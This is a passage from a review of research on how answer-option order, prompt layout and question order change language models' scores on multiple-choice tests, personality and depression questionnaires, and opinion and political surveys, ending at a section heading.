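Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had already proposed that order effects arise when a model is both unsure of the answer and prefers certain positions. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions and looked for the orders that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. On abstract algebra, GPT-4 scored 57 percent in the original order, 27 in the worst and 80 in the best. On a logic task, where GPT-4 scored 92.3 percent, its best and worst scores were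 only 13.1 points apart, compared with about 74 points for InstructGPT. The researchers chose these orders knowing the right answers, so the differences are extremes, and a random order would usually have much less effect.

The gaps were larger where the models made more errors. Many of the affected questions had two plausible answers. One asks what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive". Accuracy hardly improved when the researchers removed all but the two or three most likely options, so the number of options was not the main problem. Zheng and colleagues object that the study did not separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, so its "positional bias" may be partly token bias. Uncertainty plays a role in either case.

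Later results support it. Among the models Ok and colleagues tested, the flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Flips were also concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This held even among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so close competition between options matters whether or not the model knows the answer.

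Financial choices are closer to a value questionnaire, since they have no answer key. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios with a single letter. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would give each letter half the probability, but GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 gave nearly all of it to one letter. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58 to 42. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, Buchanan and Foster averaged out the effect of order and found that every model favoured that portfolio. All but one of the open models leaned towards the first option, and using random tokens as labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests the bias comes more from position than from the letter A.

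A typical personality item falls between these two cases. Neighbouring steps on a scale, such as "moderately accurate" and "neither accurate nor inaccurate", differ little in meaning, so their content terms will often be close. The order should matter less for a statement like "I yell at people" if training has given the model a strong tendency to reject it.

### Disagreements about direction and reasoning

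Researchers agree that the bias exists but not on which option it favours. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, review studies that report a preference for A across 43 models, a preference for the last option, and preferences that vary from model to model. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found opposite biases in two OpenAI models. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to pick its top choice when that choice came first and its rival last, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so with the order reversed. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent direction even among Llama models of different sizes trained on the same data, and adding worked examples could turn a model's bias against a letter into a bias towards it. A correction estimated for one model and prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

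The measured bias might also depend on how researchers read the answer. *Look at the Text* criticises earlier studies of selection bias for looking only at the first token of the answer, which leaves open whether the written answers are equally biased.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps has changed as models have improved. In 2023, asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step reduced Zheng and colleagues' measure of bias only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU, and it did not help on ARC-Challenge. Asking InstructGPT to explain itself before answering lowered its accuracy on all five of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's tasks.

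Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found much larger benefits from step-by-step reasoning. They moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. Reasoning cut the gap from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 12.1 to 2.7 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's gap was already small, at 3.6 points, and did not change. They describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune to position bias, but for multiple-choice questions the evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove.

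Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had one of 29.5 points in Arabic. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), changing the order of the options or the place of the right answer usually moved scores on GPQA Diamond by more than 5 points. By contrast, shuffling the options barely affected the reasoning models in Ku's study on the law school test. Part of the difference may be that GPQA is much harder, so models are unsure more often.

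Reasoning probably reduces this bias by strengthening the case for one option until it outweighs the model's preference for a letter or position. A model could argue for several answers to a personality item, so the order of the options might influence which one it argues for.

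## Can the order of the options reverse a personality score?

It can. In the clearest example, Song and colleagues gave about 1,000 IPIP items to GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model released in 2022. When the options ran from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", the model scored 3.60 for neuroticism, above the human average of 2.80. With the order reversed, it scored 2.38, below that average.

### Always choosing the first option

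In the original order, GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very accurate" for 98.89 percent of the items. To see what this does to a trait score, imagine a respondent who picks the first option every time. "Very accurate" earns 5 points on a positively keyed item and 1 point on a reverse-keyed item. If *p* is the share of positively keyed items, the average score is

5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*.

When the options are reversed, the first one is "very inaccurate" and the points are swapped. The average becomes 5 − 4*p*, which is 6 minus the original score.

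Under a different prompt, several models chose "very accurate" for every item and scored 3.62 for neuroticism, so *p* is 2.62/4, or 0.655. The table shows predictions from the same calculation for the other traits, alongside GPT-NeoX-20B's scores.

| Trait | Share positively keyed | Always first option, original order | GPT-NeoX-20B, original order | Always first option, reversed | GPT-NeoX-20B, reversed |
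|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.595 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.525 | 3.10 | 3.06 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.570 | 3.28 | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.480 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Neuroticism | 0.655 | 3.62 | 3.60 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The predictions are almost exact. The model's neuroticism score reflects how many of the questionnaire's neuroticism items are positively keyed, so it doesn't measure a trait of the model.

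The calculation also shows why some traits seem more stable than others. Reversing the options changes a position-locked model's score by 8*p* − 4 points. The change is 1.24 points for neuroticism but only 0.20 for conscientiousness, where the two kinds of item are nearly balanced. On a perfectly balanced scale, a position-locked model would score 3.0 in both orders and appear unaffected by the order, even though its answer to every item had moved from one end of the response scale to the other. Comparing only trait averages would miss this, so it is safer to compare the answers item by item.

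The spread of the answers can also reveal position-lock, but not always. GPT-NeoX-20B's answers on neuroticism had a standard deviation of 1.91, compared with 1.06 for people, because nearly all of them scored either 1 point or 5. OPT-30B, a larger model from Meta, chose option D, "moderately inaccurate", for 93 percent of the items. Those answers score 2 or 4 points, and the standard deviation was 0.99, close to the human figure. OPT-30B scored 2.67 for neuroticism in the original order and 3.31 in the reverse order, close to the 2.69 and 3.31 that a respondent would score by always picking D.

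To find a good prompt, Song and colleagues wrote 36 templates for each type of prompt and chose the one for which a model's answers depended most on the item. The study's main limitation is that all five models were base models, which were trained to continue text but not to follow instructions and are now mainly of historical interest. Current chat models seldom choose the same letter for every item on a questionnaire, but the same arithmetic applies to weaker biases. A model might follow the content on 80 percent of the neuroticism items and pick the first option on the rest. If the rest have the same mix of keys as the full scale, reversing the options still shifts the model's score by about 0.25 points.

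### Passing the order test without reading the statements

Song and colleagues also removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the option texts, so the models didn't have to match letters to options. The scores became almost perfectly stable. Four of the five models had identical profiles in both orders, with 3.38 for openness and 3.62 for neuroticism, and they kept choosing the same option when the researchers shuffled the list in three other ways.

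This was because these four models chose "very accurate" for every item, wherever that option appeared in the list. GPT-NeoX-20B chose "very inaccurate" for 99.8 percent of items. Song and colleagues then deleted the statement from the prompt, leaving an empty space, and each model still preferred the same option as before. The models had therefore passed the order test even though their answers did not depend on the statements they were meant to rate.

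Contextual calibration, with the empty statement in place of "N/A", made the answers more varied. It also brought back differences between the two orders, and Song and colleagues concluded that the tests were still unreliable. The largest difference was 0.54 points, for the neuroticism score of GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), much smaller than GPT-NeoX-20B's original shift of 1.22 points. The smaller differences don't necessarily show that calibration worked, because most of the scores were close to 3, and a respondent who answers at random also averages 3 in either order.

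Option-order symmetry is therefore necessary for a meaningful score, but not sufficient. A researcher also needs evidence that the answers depend on the content of the statements. For example, a model that calls "worry about things" accurate should tend to call "remain calm under pressure" inaccurate.

### Three prompts and their reversals

Gupta and colleagues then tested the chat models ChatGPT and Llama 2, the latter in all three sizes, on a 300-item IPIP questionnaire with 60 items per trait. They used the lettered, numbered and rating prompts described earlier, along with a reversed version of each. The reversed rating prompt swapped the ends of the scale, which was originally "1 being agree and 5 being disagree". The table gives ChatGPT's average scores.

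| Trait | Letters | Letters, reversed | Numbers | Numbers, reversed | Rating | Rating, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 4.03 | 3.32 | 3.68 | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 4.05 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.53 | 3.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 4.02 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 2.47 | 3.60 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.93 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.68 | 3.22 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 3.75 | 2.52 | 3.55 |

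Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT scores as either very open to experience or slightly closed to it. Its scores on all five traits fall from the lettered prompt to the numbered one, and fall again with the rating prompt. Neuroticism falls along with extraversion, even though anxious people tend to be less outgoing than others. A real change of personality would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which looks more like a change in how readily the model agrees with statements or in which part of the scale it uses.

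Such a general shift should mostly cancel out when a scale contains both positively keyed and reverse-keyed items. It did not, which suggests that Gupta and colleagues may not have flipped the scores of the reverse-keyed items. With the reversed lettered prompt, Llama 2 13B's neuroticism score was also 4.00 with a standard deviation of zero, so all 60 items scored exactly 4 points. Without flipping, the model only had to give the same answer 60 times, whereas with flipping it must have called every positively keyed item "moderately accurate" and every reverse-keyed item "moderately inaccurate". The researchers do not describe how they converted answers into scores.

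The same gap makes the effect of reversing the rating scale hard to interpret. For every trait, ChatGPT's scores with the original and reversed rating prompts add up to about 6 (between 5.90 and 6.17). There are two ways this could happen:

- The researchers converted the answers so that a high score always means agreement. ChatGPT then wrote similar numbers under both prompts, about 3.4 and 3.6 for openness, regardless of which end of the scale meant "agree".
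- The researchers averaged the numbers as ChatGPT wrote them. An openness score of 2.57 when 1 means "agree" and one of 3.60 when 5 means "agree" are then both mild agreement, and reversing the scale made little difference.

Gupta and colleagues' conclusion requires the former, but the published averages are compatible with both.

Their statistical tests also provide less direct evidence about order than the summary suggests. For each model they ran 30 tests, half for differences between prompts and half for order. The differences were significant in 29 tests for ChatGPT, 19 for Llama 2 70B, 26 for Llama 2 13B and 24 for Llama 2 7B. According to the preprint, however, the order tests compare the reversed prompts with each other, for example reversed letters with reversed numbers, so they repeat the comparison between prompts with the options in reverse order. Isolating the effect of order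 requires comparing a prompt with its own reversal.

The researchers compared every pair of prompts in a larger grid, and almost all of the pairs differed significantly for ChatGPT. The averages suggest that order had a less uniform effect on the other models. When the lettered options were reversed, Llama 2 70B's agreeableness rose from 3.47 to 4.00, while its other four scores moved by no more than 0.11. The study is therefore strong evidence that the choice of prompt matters, but weaker evidence about order alone.

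### How people respond to reversed scales

Gupta and colleagues cite two studies of human respondents, Rammstedt and Krebs (2007) and Robie and colleagues (2022), as evidence that reversing the response scale leaves personality scores unchanged. Song and colleagues also treat human answers as unaffected by option order. If this is right, order effects of half a point or more in language models can't be dismissed as normal in questionnaires.

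The comparison between people and models is inexact because a group's average can stay the same even if some people's scores rise and others' fall, whereas most studies of models look at each model separately. Order also affects answers in opinion surveys, so the findings on personality tests may not carry over to every kind of question. Still, people taking a personality test usually know fairly well whether they make friends easily, for example, so the layout of the page may affect their answers less.

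### Changing one detail at a time

Gupta and colleagues compared prompts that differ in several details at once. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made much smaller changes in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*. They collected 693 questions from 39 questionnaires on personality, beliefs and values, turned them into yes-or-no questions, and gave them to 17 models. They varied details such as the number of spaces after a colon or the marks between sections of the prompt, and counted how many answers stayed the same.

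GPT-4 gave the same answer 88 to 95 percent of the time, depending on how the prompt was changed. For FLAN-T5 XL, a much smaller model from Google, the range was 96 to 100 percent. Some other models stopped giving valid answers. The base version of Llama 2 13B answered every question validly when the prompt's final colon was followed by a line break, but none when it was followed by a single space. Part of the measured instability therefore comes from invalid answers rather than switches between valid ones.

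Shu and colleagues also rewrote the questions to mean the opposite, either by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing them. A consistent respondent should switch between "yes" and "no", but most of the models often failed to. This matters for personality scores because reverse-keyed items work similarly. A model that agrees both that it is talkative and that it is quiet will get the same middling extraversion score as a moderately sociable person.

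### A depression scale in reverse

The order of the options can still change the interpretation of a score in more recent chat models. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for giving questionnaires to language models and demonstrates it with the Beck Depression Inventory. Each of the inventory's 21 questions offers four statements, numbered from 0 for the healthiest (such as not feeling sad) to 3 for the most severe (such as being unbearably sad). The chosen numbers add up to a total between 0 and 63.

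In the reversed version, the most severe statement came first and was numbered 0, and the researchers converted the answers back before adding them up. The scale has no reverse-keyed items to cancel out a bias. A respondent who always picked the first statement would score 0 in the original order, which indicates no depression, and 63 in the reversed order, the highest possible score.

The actual changes were less extreme but large enough to affect the diagnosis. In the original order, GPT-4o mini scored in the range for a mild mood disturbance and Llama 3.1 70B in the range for moderate depression. Reversing the options lowered both scores significantly and moved each into a less severe range. Qwen 2.5 72B's score, which had been in the normal range, rose slightly.

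A modest preference for later options or higher numbers would explain the results for GPT-4o mini and Llama. It would raise their scores when the severe statements come last and lower them when the healthy statements do. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for position from a preference for number, because each statement's number changed along with its position. Three of the questions concern sleep, appetite and weight, where a model has little of its own to base an answer on, so even a weak preference for a number or position could decide the answer.

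Schelb and colleagues asked the models to answer as a person with a given title and surname, such as "Ms. Kim" or "Mr. Garcia", so the scores reflect how the models played these characters. The names had little effect, and only GPT-4o mini's scores differed significantly between women and men, but reversing the options changed the severity level for two of the three models.

### Tests designed for language models

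One response to these problems is to stop asking models to describe themselves. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, a test that uses 8,000 everyday situations to measure the Big Five and the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Lee, Lim and colleagues used GPT-4 to expand 71 items from two human questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. In one example, someone who walks to clear their head finds that inviting friends has made the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do. Two of the four answers fit a person high in extraversion, such as keeping the walks social, and two fit a person low in it, such as walking alone. The trait score is the percentage of situations in which the model picks a "high" answer.

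Lee and colleagues measured order sensitivity as the share of answers that changed when they reversed the options or, in TRAIT, swapped the positions of the high and low answers. These are averages over eight models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Answer format | Traits | Answers that changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | Five-step scale | Big Five | 62.0% |
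| IPIP-NEO | Five-step scale | Big Five | 62.3% |
| Anthropic's model-written questions | Yes or no | Big Five | 36.7% |
| TRAIT | Two high and two low options | Big Five | 33.5% |
| Short Dark Triad | Five-step scale | Dark Triad | 66.5% |
| Anthropic's model-written questions | Yes or no | Dark Triad | 40.2% |
| TRAIT | Two high and two low options | Dark Triad | 28.2% |

TRAIT was much more stable than the human questionnaires, but some of its advantage may come from the answer format. Two random answers on a five-step scale differ 80 percent of the time, while two random choices between "high" and "low" differ only 50 percent of the time. If Lee and colleagues counted every change on the five-step scales, the format alone could have made those tests look less stable. Anthropic's yes-or-no questions, which ask a model whether it would say a given statement, were almost as stable as TRAIT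 on the Big Five. TRAIT was clearly more stable on the Dark Triad, so its realistic situations may have helped there.

TRAIT calculates its trait scores by presenting each situation twice, with the high and low answers swapped, and averaging the probabilities. This simple form of counterbalancing reduces the effect of position but not that of the rest of the prompt. Across three prompt templates, GPT-3.5's psychopathy score was 0.4, 0.2 and 28.5 percent, and its neuroticism score was 24.2, 25.8 and 59.2 percent. GPT-4's scores varied much less, at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 percent for psychopathy and between 23.0 and 27.0 percent for neuroticism.

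TRAIT also reduced refusals. When models could answer freely, they refused about 54 percent of the Big Five Inventory's items, often on the grounds that an AI has no personality to report, but only about 3 percent of TRAIT's questions on the same traits. A trait score based on the half of a questionnaire that a model answers could be misleading even if option order had no effect.

Forced choice is another alternative to the five-step scale. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models sets of three statements and asked them to rank the statements in each set by how well they described the model. The statements in a set concerned different traits but were about equally flattering. The researchers presented every set in all six possible orders and checked how often the models ranked each pair of statements the same way.

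The index is the share of the six orders in which the more common ranking of a pair appears. A model that always ranked the statements in the order listed would score 0.5, because each statement comes before the other in exactly half of the orders. A model that ranked each pair by tossing a coin would average about 0.66, because one ranking usually appears more often by chance. The models tested scored from 0.78 for GLM-4-9B, a small open model, to 0.92 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3. The smallest models were not far above chance.

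Li and colleagues also report lower consistency for most models on an ordinary graded scale, but that index measures agreement between a model's scores on positively keyed and reverse-keyed items. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show which format is less sensitive to order.

### The order of the questions

The changes described so far affect the options or layout of a single question. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) shuffled the questions themselves. Their framework, PERSIST, uses the 71 items of the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They gave these items to models in 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each, and collected more than two million answers. The abstract mentions 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29, including two Claude models that are not open. The main tests of size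 and conversation history cover 23 models.

In most of the experiments, the models answered one question at a time in a continuing conversation, so they could see their earlier answers. These answers can act like the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, and shuffling the questions changes which pattern of answers comes first. If a conversation begins with "Is helpful and unselfish with others" and "Is a reliable worker", and the model answers 5 to both, a model that tends to repeat common or recent answers may then give "Worries a lot" a higher number than it otherwise would. If the conversation begins with "Starts quarrels with others" and "Tends to be lazy", the early answers may be low instead.

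Shuffling increased the variation only when the models could see the earlier conversation. Using paraphrased questions, Tosato and colleagues compared answers given with and without that conversation. Including it made the answers much more variable for the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, but more consistent for the four larger models. Perhaps the larger models used their earlier answers as information about the character they were describing, while the smaller ones mostly copied the pattern of numbers. The study did not test this explanation, and four models are a small sample.

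Larger models were also more consistent across question orders. Even so, the abstract reports standard deviations above 0.3, on a scale from 1 to 5, for models with more than 400 billion parameters. If these figures describe answers to individual questions, the study's main measure of variability, they could reflect fairly small changes. A model that answers 4 in 90 percent of the orders and 5 in the other 10 percent has a standard deviation of 0.3. If nine such answers varied independently, averaging them would give a trait score with a standard deviation of about 0.1. It would be higher if the answers rose and fell together, as they might when each one influences the next.

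Some of the larger models' consistency may come from extreme answers. Larger models described themselves as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, often scoring beyond the usual human range. If a model rates nearly every flattering statement 5, its answers can't vary much, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it look more stable than it is.

Reasoning before answering made the answers more variable in most cases, whereas it made answers to law school questions more consistent. This was true of GPT-OSS (OpenAI's family of open models), Qwen3, DeepSeek and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, which are the newest in any of these studies. Tosato and colleagues suggest that the models reach different answers because they construct different justifications on each run. The models were also more confident in the number they finally gave, as one would expect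 if each justification clearly supported one answer.

Part of the increase could come from random sampling. The other experiments always used the most likely token, but this one drew tokens at random, because reasoning models perform poorly otherwise. A model that samples hundreds of tokens before its answer has many more chances to diverge than one that writes a single digit. Repeating the same question order several times would show how much of the variation comes from sampling and how much from the order.

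Tosato and colleagues also checked whether the instability arises because human questionnaires ask about experiences that models don't have. They rewrote the items to suit a language model, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as they had with the original items.

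## Do measured opinions, cultural values and politics change with the format?

Measured opinions, cultural values and politics do change with the format, and in one early case a model's reported politics depended almost entirely on the order of the options. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, asked a version of GPT-3.5 for its political orientation in about 1,000 separate runs. The model almost always picked the last option. It called itself strongly conservative 99.6 percent of the time when the options ran from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", and strongly liberal 99.3 percent of the time when the order was reversed.

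In the same survey, the model rated how relevant 15 considerations, such as fairness or authority, are to deciding what is right or wrong. Its ratings were slightly closer to those of human liberals in the "liberal" runs than in the "conservative" runs, probably because its self-description was still in its context. But in both sets of runs, the ratings were closer to those of human conservatives than human liberals. The reversal therefore changed the ratings much less than it changed the self-description, although Park and colleagues did not reverse the rating scale itself.

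GPT-3.5 also gave the same answer in nearly every run on eight other questions, and on six of these at least 90 percent of its answers stayed the same when the options were reversed. In either order, more than 99 percent of runs called it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. But when asked how much praise a company chairman deserves for a helpful side effect, the model answered "a lot of praise" in 99 percent of runs with the original order and "no praise" in 96 percent with the order reversed. Repeating a question 1,000 times measures the randomness in the answers but can't reveal a bias that is the same in every run.

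This model is now obsolete, as are many others researchers have surveyed. The results below come from several generations of models, up to GPT-5.2.

### Which groups do a model's answers resemble?

Opinion studies often measure which people's answers a model's answers most resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that models assigned to the option labels with the answers of various groups of Americans. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) examined this method using 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. Most of the tests used 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey.

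People's answers are spread more evenly on some of these questions than on others. The question about sex splits Americans almost in half, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally common. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47. The entropy of each base model's answers was similar across questions, and larger models had higher entropy.

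The cause was mostly a bias towards certain letters and positions. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, especially models with a few billion parameters or fewer. To remove such biases, the researchers presented each question with its options in every possible order and averaged the answers. For OpenAI's models and for questions with many options, they used a sample of the orders. After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of model size.

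If a model always picks the same position, it chooses each of two options in half of the orders, so its average is 50–50. Counterbalancing the answer order removed this bias and left the base models' answers close to an even split. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the U.S. population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

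A model that splits its answers evenly can appear to agree with a group. Suppose a model answers 50–50 on a question where one group splits 60–40 and another 90–10. The model is 10 percentage points from the first group and 40 from the second, so it seems to represent the first group better. It would be just as close to the first group if that group split 40–60, with the opposite majority.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally appeared to agree most with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread, both in census data and in opinion surveys with about 3,800 questions in total. This could explain some of Santurkar and colleagues' findings. They reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic, and that models matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the surveys they used, the best-matched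 groups have the most evenly spread answers in their categories, and the poorly matched groups have the least evenly spread.

A language model has no sex or health insurance to report, so an even split may be its most sensible answer to the census questions. The opinion surveys are a fairer test. Three models departed from the pattern on those surveys before counterbalancing: Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions. These had used the most computation in their initial training, so current models, which are far larger, may not follow the pattern either.

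### Format effects and differences between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the effects of format with the differences between countries. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, which were among the best models available around the start of 2025. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, each with four graded options and human answers from 15 countries.

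Khan and colleagues varied the order of the answer options and the form of the answer. The options for a question such as "How important is religion in your life?" ran either from "very important" to "not at all important" or the other way, always numbered from 1 to 4. Some prompts required the model to answer with the number, and others with the full text of the option. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which the standard deviation between countries was 0.114.

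All five models' answers changed significantly, and the shifts often exceeded 0.114. One step on a four-option scale is a third of a point, so a model's average moves by about 0.114 if its answers to a third of the questions move one step in the same direction. A shift of that size is enough to change which country a model appears to resemble. However, 0.114 is a fairly low benchmark because it compares national averages, and individuals within a country differ much more than those averages do.

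The effect of reversing the options is also uncertain because Khan and colleagues, like Gupta and colleagues, do not explain exactly how they converted the answers. If they did not correct for the reversed numbering, a perfectly consistent model that averaged 0.35 in one order would average 0.65 in the other and appear to shift by 0.30. Their comparison of numbers with full text avoids this problem because it keeps the options in the same order.

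### Cultural preferences in a hiring task

Khan and colleagues also tested for cultural preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, or long-term and short-term in focus. This gave 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied how they asked for the ratings.

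| What changed | Range of effects across the six dimensions | Dimensions with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.03 to 0.09 | 5 |
| Role: hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 0.06 to 0.37 | 3 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.03 to 0.17 | 3 |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 0.02 to 0.77 | 3 |

The first two rows use one formula for effect size and the last two use another, so effect sizes are comparable only within each pair.

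Of these changes, varying the number of points on the scale comes closest to changing only the format, and its effects were small. But it also changes which answers a model can give, because the 4-point and 6-point scales have no neutral option. In a case study on valuing lives, Khan and colleagues show that removing the neutral option can produce an apparent preference.

The role had larger effects, but changing it probably does not preserve meaning. The hiring manager works for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", while the prompts for the other roles describe no such organization. This is a reason to prefer an applicant who thinks about the long term, and the role had its largest effect on long-term versus short-term orientation.

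The effect of giving reasons is hard to interpret too. The researchers told the model to explain its preference before rating the letters, but their answer template put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have chosen its rating before writing any reasons. The experiment shows that models' cultural preferences depend on how researchers ask for them, even without a questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on the layout.

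### Are opinions less stable than factual answers?

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on factual and belief-style questions. The factual questions came from MMLU, ARC and a test of cultural knowledge, and the belief-style questions came from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The researchers changed the prompts in seven ways and measured consistency, the share of a question's versions that received the most common answer.

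| What changed | Factual questions | Belief-style questions |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Separators, spacing, capitals and layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Option order seems to matter far more than anything else, but these two figures may be misleading. Suppose a researcher rotates four options so that each text appears once behind each letter. A model that always chooses the same text will answer A, B, C and D once each, so its consistency is 1 if the researcher compares texts and 0.25 if the researcher compares letters. A model that always chooses the same letter will score 0.25 for texts and 1 for letters. A low figure can therefore mean that a model ignored the content or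 that it followed the content perfectly, depending on which the researcher compared.

Kamal and colleagues clearly describe mapping answers back to their content only for the test that replaced the labels. When they shuffled the options, they tracked the correct answer "when one exists", but they do not mention a similar step for the belief-style questions.

Even the consistency of 0.485 on factual questions looks too low. If the researchers compared the text of the answers rather than the letters, average consistency could not be lower than average accuracy, because the most common answer to a question is at least as common as the correct one. The models would then have answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, which would be surprising, since the small models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study averaged about 80 percent on ARC-Challenge with most prompts. The figures for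 option order probably overstate the instability because they count some cases in which the model chose the same answer and only its letter changed.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on these figures. When changes in option order are excluded, average consistency is 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for belief-style questions. The largest remaining gap is 13 percentage points, for changes in layout such as separators and spacing. Some of this gap may come from graded scales, since a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a change just as much as a move to "strongly disagree". Kamal and colleagues do not report which model versions they used, so it is unclear how current the results are.

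### Forced choice and free text in political tests

The Political Compass Test is probably the best-known political questionnaire that researchers give to language models. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral answer. It gives a score from −10 to 10 on each of two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

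In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models and found that 10 had used prompts designed to make the model pick an option. They then gave the test to ten models, all now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using prompts that listed the options but did not require the model to choose one.

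Most of the models rarely gave a valid answer. Both versions of GPT-4 and one version of GPT-3.5 never did, and the other version of GPT-3.5 did once. A version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate, with valid answers to 76 percent of the statements. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers. Of these, 95 contained a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and only 6 contained a refusal to answer.

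Adding pressure to the prompt affected the models differently. GPT-3.5 answered at least 81 percent of the statements when the prompt told it to reply only with a label, or added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers. Llama 2 complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A comparison of these models' politics would therefore depend on how the demand was worded, and could leave out GPT-4.

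The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on the statements. Another model classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing, and its classifications matched those of human readers in at least 99 percent of the cases the readers checked. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23 statements. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

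On each axis, most of these changes moved the models in one direction, towards the economic right or libertarian positions. But every change was from agreement to disagreement, so a general drop in agreement could explain them. Disagreeing with a left-wing statement moves a model's score to the right, and disagreeing with an authoritarian one makes it more libertarian. The political shift may therefore reflect which statements the models had previously agreed with. Similarly, a tendency to agree can raise or lower a trait score on a personality scale with unequal numbers of positive and reverse-keyed items.

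The free text may not show the model's real opinion, even though people often use chatbots to write. It also came from prompts that demanded a clear stance, and it varied with their wording. In free text, GPT-3.5 agreed with 13 of the statements under some prompts and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral 7B did the same with 10.

### Paraphrase and political coordinates

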